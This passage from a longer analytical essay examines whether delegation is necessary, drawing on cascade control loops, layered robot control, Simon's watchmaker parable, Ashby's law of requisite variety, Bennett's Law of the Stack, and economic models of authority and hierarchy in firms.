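The control.com chapter calls a faster inner loop "non-negotiable". If the inner loop is slow, it is still responding to an old reference value when the outer controller sends a new one, much as subordinates work on an old version of a task when their supervisor changes it before they can finish. The outer controller changes the reference value further because it has not yet measured a result, and the two loops start to oscillate.

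Engineers disagree somewhat about how much time-scale separation is enough. MathWorks gives its inner loop a bandwidth of 2 radians per second and its outer loop 0.2, a factor of ten. (Bandwidth measures how fast a variation a loop can follow.) The consultant Greg McMillan recommends a factor of five in *Five Rules* and four in the Control Global article. Contributors to McMillan's *Ask the Automation Pros* give figures between three and five. One of them, Mark Darby, warns that at about three or below the loops interfere and performance gets much worse, even if the engineers' models are exact. Some of these figures compare process lags, while others compare the responses of the finished loops.

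When engineers can't separate two loops enough to follow the rule, Darby recommends external-reset feedback. The outer controller calculates its integral term from the value the inner loop has actually reached, not from the setpoints it sent earlier. This keeps its setpoints from getting far ahead of what the inner loop has achieved.

Darby compares this to internal model control, in which the controller runs a model of the process alongside the real one. He has used that technique in distillation columns, where a slow composition analyser often sits above a temperature loop without enough separation in speed between them. Brosilow and Joseph's textbook bases its treatment of cascades on internal model control, which O'Reilly's page for the chapter, *Cascade Control*, describes as "an alternate way of thinking about cascade control". Changing the control structure can therefore relax the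 rule, so "non-negotiable" is too strong. But the change doesn't make the inner loop faster, and Control Global notes that errors still get larger when that loop is too slow, even if the engineer has prevented oscillation.

The same dependence determines the order of tuning. The MIT notes recommend tuning the inner loop first, with the outer controller in manual, and then tuning the outer loop with the inner one running. The outer controller can affect its variable only through the inner loop, which can hold its reference value whether or not anything above it is working. The outer controller's process also includes the finished inner loop, so retuning the inner loop later would change that process, as the shift in the outer controller's stability limit from 4.32 to 7.0 shows.

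The inner loop mainly has to be fast, and it doesn't have to be accurate. Russ Rhinehart, another contributor to McMillan's column, says that an inner controller without an integral term is often fully satisfactory, because the outer loop's integral term makes up for a moderate shortfall.

### Four ways to lose the inner loop

An inner controller usually has three modes. In manual mode, an operator fixes its output, so it corrects nothing, as in the last row of the table. In cascade mode, it takes its reference value from the outer controller. In automatic mode, it takes that value from an operator instead, so the outer controller's output has no effect. Automatic mode is easy to overlook because the inner loop still works well. In the example, the inner loop still cuts an upstream disturbance from 1 to 0.1, but a downstream disturbance of 1 gets through at full strength.

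An inner loop that is too slow can be worse than none. Control Guru's *An Implementation Recipe for Cascade Control* warns that the cascade fails if the inner loop can't keep up with its changing reference value. In McMillan's column, Brian Hrankowsky gives the example of chemical reactors with heating jackets. A cascade makes sense on a large vessel because the jacket responds faster than the contents. But the jacket may be slower on a small vessel, and engineers who copy the cascade from a previous plant then have to slow the outer loop to keep it stable. Hrankowsky recommends a single loop for these vessels, and for very small ones he would control only the jacket.

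The effect of a sensor fault depends on how the sensor fails. If the inner sensor in the example reads 1 too high, the inner loop alone would hold *x* 0.9 too low. The outer loop reduces this error to 0.2, and an outer loop with an integral term would remove it. Rhinehart gives such calibration errors as one reason to keep the outer measurement.

A dead sensor is more serious. A Control Global article warns that some flow meters lose their signal at low flow. If a meter falsely reads zero, a flow controller with an integral term keeps opening its valve, even if the outer controller lowers the target flow, unless the target is set to zero. The article recommends switching to a flow estimated from the valve's position. Wrong modes and false readings have also contributed to aircraft accidents.

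Saturation can happen even when every part works and the operator has set every mode correctly. Suppose the valve in the example can push back with a strength of at most 0.5. A disturbance of 1 then leaves an error of 0.5, with or without an inner loop. The outer controller's order grows from 0.087 to 2, but the valve is already at its limit. The single loop and the cascade also scored about equally in Franks and Worley's start-up tests, because both spent most of the time at maximum output.

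### Windup

Saturation also causes harm through the integral term. Suppose the dryer's outer controller raises the inlet reference value by one degree for every ten degree-minutes of error. The steam supply weakens, the inner controller opens the valve fully, and the outlet stays five degrees too cold for an hour. Over that hour, the integral term raises the reference value by 30 degrees without any effect.

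When full steam returns, the inner loop heats the air towards the outer loop's target, which is 30 degrees too high. The outer integral term falls only while the outlet is too hot, so it needs another 300 degree-minutes of error to return to its starting value, such as an hour at five degrees too hot. Engineers call this windup. The controller's proportional term reduces the effects, but they can still last long after the disturbance ends.

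In a single loop, the fix is for the controller to stop adding to the integral term while its output is at a limit. This isn't enough in a cascade, because the outer controller's output is a temperature setting, which may be well inside its permitted range while the valve two steps below is fully open. The outer controller therefore needs a signal that the limit has been reached. An engineer can have the inner controller send this signal when it is saturated and make the outer one freeze its integral term in response.

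External-reset feedback achieves this without a separate signal. The outer controller sets the inner loop's target to the measured inlet temperature, smoothed over time, plus an amount proportional to the present outlet error. If the inlet is stuck at 80 °C and the outlet is 5 °C too cold, a controller with a gain of 1 sets the target to 85 °C, and the target is still 85 °C an hour later. As the outlet error shrinks, the target falls back towards the temperature the inner loop can deliver.

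O'Reilly's *Cascade IMC* describes a similar remedy for controllers that contain a model. The controller feeds its model the measured flow instead of the ordered flow, so the model's predictions stay realistic when the valve reaches its limit. Campo's Caltech thesis (1990) develops a general theory for systems with many inputs and outputs, covering both windup and "bumpless transfer", or changing from one controller or mode to another without a jolt.

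None of these schemes gives a saturated valve more capacity. Lecture slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, therefore include keeping the lower layer away from its limits among the higher layer's tasks. Another set of NTNU slides advises against giving a lower loop a valve that would be fully open or shut when the plant is running at its best. Engineers who use such a valve anyway must either reassign the loop when the valve reaches its limit or pay to keep some of the valve's range in reserve.

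### From cascades to a theory of layers

Matni and colleagues want a theory that covers more than pairs of loops. They start with the single large problem of finding a rule for the motors that completes a mission, obeys the physics and keeps the system in the safe region. They then give each layer its own version of the plan, without requiring the versions to match exactly. For a small wheeled robot, a decision layer chooses squares on a grid, a planning layer draws a path through the squares, and a feedback layer follows the path.

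This makes the problem manageable, but the robot no longer follows the path exactly. The planner has to allow for the difference, called the tracking error. In the robot example, the space is two units wide, and the planner keeps its path inside tighter boundaries on the assumption that the feedback layer will keep the robot within 0.05 units of the path.

One of their theorems gives a more exact version of time-scale separation. A planner issues safe velocities, which let the distance to an obstacle shrink at a rate of at most *α* times the remaining distance. The feedback layer's error in following those velocities decays at a rate *λ*. The robot stays safe if *λ* is greater than *α* and the robot starts far enough from the obstacle. The distance needed is proportional to the initial error divided by *λ − α*. With an initial error of 0.1 metres per second, *α* = 1 per second and the other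 constants set to 1, the robot must start 10 centimetres away if *λ* = 2 and a metre away if *λ* = 1.1. So the lower layer doesn't have to be five times faster than the higher one for safety, but if it is barely faster, the robot needs a much larger starting distance.

The planner doesn't need a model of how the robot moves its limbs or rotors, as long as the robot follows commanded velocities well. Matni and colleagues report experiments in which a drone and a four-legged robot avoided obstacles using the same rule for safe velocities. In another experiment, a commercial robot arm did kitchen tasks without collisions, although the researchers had no access to its built-in controllers. Matni and colleagues call this approach virtualization, because the lower layer lets the planner treat a complicated, unstable machine as a simple one. The approach fails when a plan requires more than the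 lower layer can track.

Saturation is one way for that to happen. In *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025) show an example in which the planned path stays safe but the machine following it strays into the unsafe area, partly because its actuators are at their limits. Their method calculates the largest possible tracking error in advance and tightens the planner's constraints to match. In typical applications, that error is proportional to the largest command the planner may give, so a planner limited to smaller commands can plan paths closer to the edge of the safe area. For linear systems, the method guarantees that the actuators stay within their limits at every step of the fast controller, but it guarantees that the machine is in the safe area only at the planner's slower steps.

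Matni and colleagues also give a reason for layers to differ in speed. In both nerves and machines, faster hardware tends to be less precise. In their simplest model, a correction that arrives *T* steps late and carries *R* bits of information leaves a worst-case error of *T + 1/(2ᴿ − 1)*, for disturbances no larger than 1. After an unexpected bump, a reflex with a delay of one step and two bits would leave an error of 1.33, while vision with a delay of four steps and eight bits would leave just over 4. But for a bend in the road that is visible well in advance, the delay term disappears, and vision leaves an error of only 0.004. A system that uses both handles bumps nearly as well as the reflex and bends nearly as well as vision. Results from a driving-game experiment were broadly in line with this model.

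In this last model, however, the commands from vision and reflex add up at the muscles and neither sets the other's reference value, so it isn't delegation. It supports dividing work between fast and slow controllers, a weaker conclusion than the cascade examples support. The theory is also an incomplete guide to design. Matni and colleagues say engineers still have no quantitative way to decide how many layers a system should have or what information the layers should exchange.

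## Theorems on what layers can and cannot achieve

Cascades and layered robots are examples of delegation helping particular machines, but the claim that delegation is necessary covers every possible agent, so it needs a general proof. The three best candidates are a calculation about watchmakers, a law from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) and a recent theorem about stacks of layers. All three fail to prove the claim, for different reasons.

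### The two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the phone rings, a watchmaker must put down his work, and anything unfinished falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. His finished subassemblies hold together, so an interruption undoes only the subassembly he is working on.

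Suppose there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a piece. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of teaching notes from MIT, works out the expected number of steps. If *p* is the chance of interruption, adding one piece takes *T = 1/(1 − p)* tries on average, and each try requires the watchmaker to have put together all the earlier pieces. The expected number of steps for *k* pieces is therefore *Sₖ = T(1 + Sₖ₋₁)*, which adds up to

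*Sₖ = ((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1) / p*.

For ten pieces this gives 10.57 steps. Hora completes 111 assemblies per watch (100 small, ten larger and the watch itself), so he needs about 1,174 steps. Tempus needs about 2,316,257, nearly 2,000 times as many.

Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to build a watch. He compared the work each man loses per interruption, which is about 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora. But nine out of ten of Hora's attempts finish without an interruption, so he should have compared the average work per attempt, finished or not, which is about 100 steps for Tempus and 9.6 for Hora. This correction roughly halves his figure.

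The ratio depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

| Chance of interruption per piece | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 |

When interruptions are rare, Hora is slightly slower than Tempus because joining subassemblies is extra work. He becomes faster once interruptions are more frequent than about one in 5,000 pieces. This advantage depends entirely on finished subassemblies staying intact. If they also fell apart at every interruption, he would need 1,110 consecutive steps without one. At a 1% chance of interruption per step, that would take about seven million steps on average, three times as many as Tempus needs.

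Simon used the parable to explain why hierarchies are so common in nature. Complex things evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms, so hierarchies are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. He warned readers not to take the numbers seriously for biology. The argument is also about speed. Tempus does eventually finish his watches, so the parable doesn't prove that a complex system without subassemblies is impossible.

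Simon's watchmaker parable has even less to do with delegation than it first appears. Simon calls any system of parts within parts a hierarchy, even if no part is subordinate to another, and by that definition a diamond is a hierarchy. Hora's subassemblies have no targets and correct no errors. Saltzer separates two uses of hierarchy, stability and delegation, and illustrates delegation with internet names. One office couldn't name every computer in the world, so a central office creates "edu" and leaves the names inside it to someone else, who creates "mit" and does the same. Eventually a person in one building can call a computer "ginger" and know that its full name is unique. Unlike Hora's subassemblies, these levels aren't there to protect unfinished work from interruptions.

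Another of Simon's examples comes closer to delegation. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly would need 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 500. The burglar could also give each dial to a different helper, because a helper can tell when one dial is right without knowing anything about the others. A delegate needs a local sign of success like this, since without the clicks the helpers would have to coordinate every attempt.

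### Why a summary can be enough

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts form groups with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. In the short run, each group behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each group's behavior depends on the others only through their overall state.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. After several hours, the cubicles within a room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the rooms match too. Suppose the building has two rooms of two cubicles each, and each cubicle shares a wall with one cubicle in the other room. If heat passes through a partition 100 times as easily as through a wall, temperature differences within a room fade about 100 times as fast as the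 difference between the two rooms' averages. Once the differences within rooms have faded, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change.

A higher-level controller in such a system can work slowly and from summaries, like the top layer of the delivery robot, whose only input from below is whether the robot has arrived. But near-decomposability is an assumption, and a complex system may not satisfy it. Simon says nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small share of all conceivable systems, although he thinks they are common in nature.

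Others think Simon was too hopeful. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, points out that complex systems also have connections that cut across the hierarchy. These connections are nonlinear, so a weak one may have large effects that are hard to predict. *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post about social science, objects that some important social bodies don't fit inside any one larger system. For example, a business lobby may influence both a government department and a hospital chain's strategy. A manager who relies on departmental averages could miss both kinds of connection.

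### Matching responses to disturbances

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, W. Ross Ashby (1956) used a game to work out how many different responses a regulator needs. One player, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. The regulator's goal is to get the same outcome every time. Ashby assumes at first that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always gives the same response gets a different outcome for each disturbance.

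The law of requisite variety follows by counting. In a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response, an outcome appears at most once in each column. A regulator with *c* responses can therefore produce the same outcome for at most *c* disturbances, so *r* disturbances lead to at least *r/c* different outcomes. With 64 disturbances, the regulator needs 64 responses to hold one constant outcome, and with 16 responses it must allow at least four outcomes. Measured in bits, the second case has six bits of disturbance and four of response, which leaves at least two bits of outcome.

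Ashby says the law of requisite variety "owes nothing to experiment", because it is a fact about tables. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a limited tautology and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook effective controllers. The warning applies mainly to a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs as much variety as its surroundings. Ashby allowed for tables where outcomes repeat within a column. If each outcome appears four times per column, 16 responses may be enough for 64 disturbances. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons.

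Lower-level controllers can reduce the number of responses that the top controller needs. Suppose the industrial dryer's steam supply can be in 16 states, the incoming solid can have four degrees of wetness, and each of the 64 combinations needs a different valve position. A single controller has to choose among 64 positions. In a cascade, the outer controller only has to choose among four target temperatures to suit the wetness, and the inner controller chooses one of 16 valve positions to reach that target with the steam available.

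This works only if the inner controller completely removes the effect of the steam and the right target depends on wetness alone. If the state of the steam also affected how quickly the solid dried at a given air temperature, the right target would depend on both, and the outer controller might need 64 targets again. The outer controller must also be able to tell the four degrees of wetness apart. The dryer as a whole still needs 64 valve positions, four sets of 16. If half of them stopped working, the outlet temperature would still take at least two different values, and the outer controller couldn't fix this with new targets because they all act through the same valve.

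Ashby himself describes this relation by adding a controller that chooses the regulator's target. If the regulator is perfect, the controller gets whatever outcome it chooses, despite the disturbances. This proves the widening claim for an ideal case, but not the necessity claim, because a single controller with 64 responses satisfies the law equally well.

The law becomes an argument for delegation when the top controller can send only a limited number of orders. One of Ashby's exercises describes a ship whose bridge can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of 50 rudder positions every second. The bridge can therefore send at most about 6.3 bits per second, and this also limits how much disturbance it can cancel. Engine-room staff who hold the ordered speed handle disturbances to it without using any of this capacity. Ashby applied the same reasoning to Hitler, concluding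 that he could regulate Germany only as much as one man could, however total his control was said to be. The management theorist Stafford Beer later built a theory of organisations on Ashby's law.

### Weaker controllers, more levels

The Finnish social philosopher Arvid Aulin, writing as Aulin-Ahmavaara (1979), in *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy*, extended Ashby's theory to social hierarchies. Having many responses is of little use to a regulator that doesn't know which one to choose. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* gives Aulin's inequality for this:

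*H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K*.

*H(E)* is the variety of the outcomes in bits, *H(D)* that of the disturbances and *H(R)* that of the responses. *K* is the variety removed by passive buffering, such as insulation, and *H(R|D)* is the uncertainty that remains about the regulator's response once the disturbance is known. A regulator that chooses among 64 responses at random has six bits of variety and six bits of remaining uncertainty. These cancel out, so its responses do nothing to reduce the variety of the outcomes.

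According to Aulin's law, as stated in *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Joslyn, 1993), weaker and more uncertain regulators need more hierarchy to get the same result. Suppose each level can respond in four ways and passes on whatever variety it can't remove. Each level then removes at most two bits, so handling 64 disturbances (six bits) takes at least three levels. With one bit of uncertainty at each level, it takes at least six.

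However, a regulator with 64 responses and no uncertainty needs only one level. Under the law, hierarchy compensates for weak regulators, so a sufficiently capable one can do without it. Principia Cybernetica's *Control hierarchy* adds that every extra level brings noise and delay, and recommends making each layer as capable as possible before adding another. The inequality also doesn't explain why the regulators should be stacked, since three regulators with four responses each also have 64 combined responses when they work side by side.

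According to *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy*, Aulin concluded from the law that a society needs less hierarchy as its production per person rises, so democracy flourishes as the economy grows. This may be true, but the inequality can't establish it without evidence about real societies, including evidence that richer ones have better regulators.

### The Law of the Stack

*Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024, revised 2026) presents a theorem about how one layer limits the next. Each layer has a finite vocabulary of facts that can be true or false. Suppose the lowest layer has three: the lamp is on, the door is open and the fan is running. A statement is any set of facts that can be true together, including the empty set, so these three facts make eight statements.

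A policy is a statement the system commits to, and it is correct for a task if it allows exactly the right outputs for the task's inputs. The policy's extension is the set of all statements that contain it, with or without further facts, and the policy's weakness is the size of that set. "The lamp is on" has a weakness of four, because the door and the fan are undecided. "The lamp is on and the door is open" has a weakness of two. A weaker policy commits the system to less. Bennett expects weaker policies to generalise better, and cites earlier experiments in which a system that preferred weak policies outperformed one that preferred simple policies by 110–500%.

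The lower layer's policy determines the higher layer's vocabulary, because each statement in the policy's extension becomes a fact that the higher layer can use. The higher layer has four facts if the lower layer commits only to the lamp, and two if it commits to both the lamp and the door.

Bennett measures adaptability at the higher layer by its utility, defined as the weakness of the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. If *w* is the weakness of the policy one layer down, the Law of the Stack is

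*utility + number of correct outputs ≤ 2ʷ*.

The bound can be proved by counting statements at the higher layer. By definition, the left side equals the weakness of the weakest correct policy, which is a number of these statements. A layer with *n* facts has at most *2ⁿ* statements, since each fact is either in a statement or not. And *n* is at most *w*, because each statement in the lower policy's extension supplies at most one fact. In the example, the ceiling is 16 if the lower layer commits only to the lamp, and 4 if it commits to the lamp and the door. The higher layer must have at least one correct policy, because otherwise its utility is undefined.

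Bennett uses "delegation" to refer to the level at which a system adapts. A thermostat with a fixed rule is a delegate in the sense used so far, because someone sets its target and leaves the heating to it, but not in Bennett's sense, because its rule never adapts. He argues that computers are less adaptable than living things because engineers fix the hardware and let only the software change. In Levin's multiscale view of biology, by contrast, cells and organs solve problems of their own.

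The theorem gives this argument only limited support. It concerns how many options the lower policy leaves open, not whether that policy can change. A processor's instruction set, for example, stays fixed after manufacture but allows an enormous number of programs.

A weak lower policy raises the upper bound on utility, but the higher layer may still fall far short of that bound. Bennett writes that raising utility requires at least a weaker policy below, but this follows only for a system already at its upper bound. Any other system may be able to improve without a change to its lower policy.

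Most real systems are probably far from the ceiling, because it rises exponentially. A lower policy with a weakness of ten has a ceiling of 1,024, while one with a weakness of 300 has a ceiling above 10⁹⁰. The count also includes many duplicates. The 16 higher-layer statements in the example describe only five different conditions, because combining "the lamp is on" with "the lamp is on and the door is open" gives the same condition as the longer statement alone.

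Bennett derives a similar limit on free energy, the quantity that agents minimise in active inference. He assumes that all futures in which the agent survives are equally good, which makes minimising free energy the same as keeping as many of them open as possible. With a million such futures, a lower policy with a weakness of ten leaves at least ten bits of free energy that the higher layer can't remove. With a weakness of 20, the limit disappears. The mathematics supports Bennett's claim that delegation is necessary, but only in a modest sense. A higher layer can't adapt much if the lower layer has almost no options left, but the lower layer doesn't need to contain controllers with their own targets.

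### When the parts share no policy

Bennett also uses the framework to describe how a collective breaks up. Each part has a set of policies that work for it, and the collective can act as one only if some policy belongs to every part's set. Orders from above remove policies from these sets. If no common policy is left, the system is over-constrained and can continue only through what Bennett calls a splinter, a single part or a group of parts that still share a policy.

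Suppose three teams need a day for a joint meeting. The first can meet from Monday to Wednesday, the second from Tuesday to Thursday and the third from Wednesday to Friday, so they choose Wednesday. Then head office reserves the first team's Wednesdays for writing reports. Every team still has at least two possible days, but no day suits all three. The first two can meet on Tuesday, or the last two on Wednesday or Thursday.

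Bennett compares this to cancer but says it is only an analogy. The causes seem to differ, since Levin's cancer cells have lost contact with their neighbours, whereas Bennett's parts lose their common policy because they have too many constraints. His proof that an over-constrained system can act only through splinters does little more than restate the definition, because if no policy suits every part, any policy leaves out at least one. Bennett also suggests that the parts will start to compete, but this doesn't follow from the proof.

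His advice is to use the weakest constraints that still produce the desired behaviour. This is sound within the model, because lifting a constraint never removes a common policy. But the model's constraints can only remove options, while real managers can also add options. If the first team's own work left it free only on Monday, removing rules wouldn't help, but head office could hire cover so that the team could meet the other two on Wednesday. Even when a common policy exists, the parts still have to settle on it. If all three teams were free on both Wednesday and Thursday, someone would have to pick the day.

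## Models of firms: what to hand down and what to pass up

Anyone who runs a firm must choose which decisions to delegate and which problems should come back up. In *Shop Management*, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911) described managers swamped by "an ocean of letters and reports", who initialled everything because they thought this kept them in touch with the business. Under his exception principle, the manager gets only condensed reports, in which an assistant has already marked every result much better or much worse than past averages or the standard. If 38 of 40 machines made their usual number of parts, the manager reads about the other two. This leaves him time for policy and for judging the important people under him.

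The principle works only as well as the standard used for comparison. If output falls by 1% a month and the assistant compares each month with the average of the previous three, every month looks about 2% low. An assistant who marks differences of 5% or more will mark nothing, even though output drops by 11% in a year.

Taylor left his workers little to decide. He wanted to concentrate brain work in a planning department that sent out written instructions. *Frederick Winslow Taylor*, a University of Alberta web page, quotes him telling an audience in 1906, "We do not want any initiative." A firm can follow the exception principle and still delegate very little to the shop floor, because the planners choose the means.

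### Workers who learn the common problems

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano published a model in which workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest up. Each worker meets one problem per period and produces something only if she or someone she asks can solve it (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014, *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*). Learning is costly, so workers learn to solve only the common problems. They take the others to a manager who has learned to solve rarer ones, and she may pass the rarest to someone above her.

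Workers at the bottom of the hierarchy should handle the common problems. If a manager knew how to solve some problems that came up more often than an equally large set known to the workers, they could swap the two sets. Learning costs and output would stay the same, but the workers would have to ask for help less often. The case for passing problems up a hierarchy also assumes that workers can't tell who has the answer. When it's clear who does, they can go directly to that person, as someone with a burst pipe calls a plumber.

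The number of workers a manager can serve follows from her time. Let *F* be the share of problems that workers solve themselves, and *h* the share of a period that the manager spends on each question. With *n* workers she gets *n(1 − F)* questions, which take *hn(1 − F)* of her time. She has only one period's worth, so the largest team she can serve is

*n = 1 / (h(1 − F))*.

With *h* = 0.1 and *F* = 0.8, she can serve 50 workers. If *F* falls to 0.6, she can serve only 25, because workers pass up 40% of problems instead of 20%. If all 50 stay, their questions need twice the time she has. She also may not be able to answer the new ones. In the best arrangement, the knowledge of different layers doesn't overlap, so she has never learned the common problems. Each question takes up her time even when she doesn't know the answer.

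A larger team isn't always better, because training workers is costly. Suppose problems become exponentially rarer down the list, with a frequency of *e⁻ᶻ* at position *z*, and learning one unit of the list costs 0.05 of the value of a solved problem. Someone working alone should learn to solve 95% of problems, netting 0.80 per period. With a manager and *h* = 0.1, workers should learn to solve only 59%. The manager then serves 24 of them, and the team nets 0.91 per head, including her. Training the workers to solve 80% would let her serve 50 but reduce net output per head slightly, to 0.90.

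If a faster way of asking halves *h*, the best team still has about 26 workers, but they now learn only 22% of problems instead of 59%. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg quote the economist Harold Demsetz, who wrote, "Direction substitutes for education." The workers also become more dependent on the manager, because they can solve fewer problems when she is away.

The model leaves out much of what makes escalation hard in practice. In the model, workers always recognise a problem they can't solve, so they never give a confident wrong answer instead of passing the problem to the manager. They also learn nothing from her answers, since the same problem never comes up twice. The formula also assumes that she spends all her time answering questions, whereas Taylor wanted to free the manager for policy. If she keeps half her time for planning, she can support a team of only 25 instead of 50.

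Even if she did no planning, she couldn't serve 50 people promptly, because questions arrive irregularly. In the simplest model of a queue, when a manager is busy 90% of the time, people wait on average nine times as long as a question takes to answer, and the wait grows without limit as she approaches 100%. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on team size, and the best size also depends on how much the firm loses from delay. The formula's inputs can at least be measured, and Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite evidence from US law firms that more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams.

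### Initiative and control

Everyone in Garicano's model wants the same thing, but real subordinates may prefer a project that helps their careers or saves them work. To study this situation, Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss may have the right to reject a proposal she knows nothing about, but if she approves it for fear of choosing something worse, her subordinate has real authority.

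In their model, the two face several projects that look alike at first, some of them very bad. The boss's favourite would earn her *B*. The subordinate's favourite would earn her only *αB* on average, where *α* measures how well his choice suits her. She learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and he does with probability *e*. Whoever has formal authority picks a favourite if informed and otherwise accepts the other's proposal. Before the cost of learning, the boss can expect

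*EB + (1 − E)eαB* if she keeps formal authority, and *eαB + (1 − e)EB* if she gives it up.

Keeping authority gives the boss *Ee(1 − α)B* more than delegating does, which is the value of overruling her subordinate when both are informed. If *E* and *e* were fixed, she would therefore never gain by delegating. But a subordinate who knows that his boss may overrule him has less reason to investigate, so delegating raises *e* and can leave her better off.

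The table shows this for a case in which each person's favourite project is worth 1 to that person. Learning reduces the boss's payoff by *E²* and the subordinate's by 0.625*e²*. The boss's favourite suits the subordinate as well as the subordinate's favourite suits the boss.

| Match of interests | Who has formal authority | Chance subordinate is informed | Chance boss is informed | Boss's net gain |
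|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Boss | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | Subordinate | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 0.4 | Boss | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | Subordinate | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

A boss gains from delegating a decision when her subordinate's interests match hers well, because his extra initiative is worth more than the control she loses. If their interests match badly, she does better to keep the decision, even though he then investigates much less. Aghion and Tirole add that she should also keep decisions she already knows a lot about, since his initiative matters less there.

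Formal authority also affects what information subordinates pass up. A subordinate may have information that would make it easier for his boss to investigate. If she can overrule him, he gains by sharing it only when the match of interests is greater than his own chance of being informed. She may therefore learn least from the subordinates she most needs to check, those whose interests match hers least. In the table, a subordinate would share the information at a match of 0.8, where his chance of being informed is 0.59, but not at 0.4, where it is 0.48.

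Aghion and Tirole find, surprisingly, that a boss should overload herself by taking on more subordinates than would be worthwhile if their effort were fixed. Her subordinates can then trust that she won't have time to interfere, so they investigate more. Promising to spend that time playing golf wouldn't work, because she could gain by breaking the promise. Researchers could test this by checking whether subordinates prepare proposals more thoroughly when their bosses are busier. Real authority is harder to measure. For example, counting how often a boss overrules people misses the proposals they never made because they expected her to refuse.

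Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, doubt that a boss can give up formal authority inside a firm, because she can always overturn the decision later. If so, any delegation has to be informal. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss with many subordinates can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Alternatively, she could let people start projects without approval and make it costly to stop them, so that she steps in only when the loss would otherwise be large. Engineers don't have this problem with a flow controller, because it corrects just as strongly no matter how often an operator overrides it.

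### Asking for advice instead

A boss who lacks information can also keep the decision and ask her subordinate what to do. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that she should delegate instead, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty.

For example, suppose a shop needs between 0 and 100 pallets of stock, and head office considers every amount equally likely. The shop manager knows the right number but always wants ten more. If head office lets him order, he orders ten too many, a squared error of 100. If head office instead asks him for the right number and orders what he reports, he will exaggerate, so it can't rely on an exact figure. The most he can credibly tell it is whether the shop needs more or less than 30 pallets. Head office then orders 15 or 65, and the average squared error is about 308, about three times the error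 under delegation.

If he wants 30 pallets too many, delegation produces a squared error of 900. Head office can no longer rely on his advice, but it can order 50 pallets every time, which gives an average squared error of 833. It should also keep the decision if he wants only ten too many but the need is sure to be between 40 and 60, because ordering 50 then gives an average squared error of 33.

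Dessein finds that keeping a veto over the subordinate's choice usually leaves the boss worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict between them is extreme. The case for asking only for advice is stronger when the expert chooses what to learn, as in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*. An expert with the power to decide learns which action is best for himself and takes it. If he can only advise, he knows that the boss will discount such information, which can give him a reason to learn things that are useful to both of them.

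Economists have had trouble explaining why anyone delegates. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, describes the revelation principle, according to which headquarters can reproduce the results of any division of authority by having everyone report what they know, making all the decisions itself and sending out instructions. This requires that communication and calculation be free and that headquarters can commit in advance to how it will use the reports. In the stock example, head office could promise to order whatever number the shop manager reported, which would in effect be delegation. The necessity claim therefore fails for an ideal firm, much as it did for the very fast controller. Real firms have to delegate because their managers have limited time and nobody can write a binding rule for every report.

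### What gets lost on the way down

Adding layers lets a firm grow when each manager can oversee only a few people, but every layer is another chance for an instruction to go wrong. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this to explain why firms don't grow forever. In Mookherjee's account, each hand-off preserves only a fraction of what the top intended, and the fractions multiply. If each hand-off preserves 90%, then 0.9⁵, or 59%, remains after five hand-offs. A firm with five layers, including the owner and the workers, has only four hand-offs, so 66% reaches the workers.

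Small differences in the loss have large effects on the size of the firm. Suppose each manager oversees five people and earns 1.5 times as much as each of them, and workers would produce twice the value of their wages if nothing were lost. If 10% is lost at each hand-off, the most profitable firm has three layers and 25 workers. If 5% is lost, it has seven layers and 15,625 workers. Predicting the size of a real firm from this model would require measuring the loss very precisely.

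Mookherjee mainly criticizes Williamson's model for not explaining where the loss comes from. Williamson pointed to experiments in which a message changed as people passed it along a chain, although each of them believed they had repeated everything important. Shirking is another possible cause, but it need not have the same effect. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) show that if employees can't tell when their supervisors are checking on them, the height of the hierarchy puts no limit on the size of the firm.

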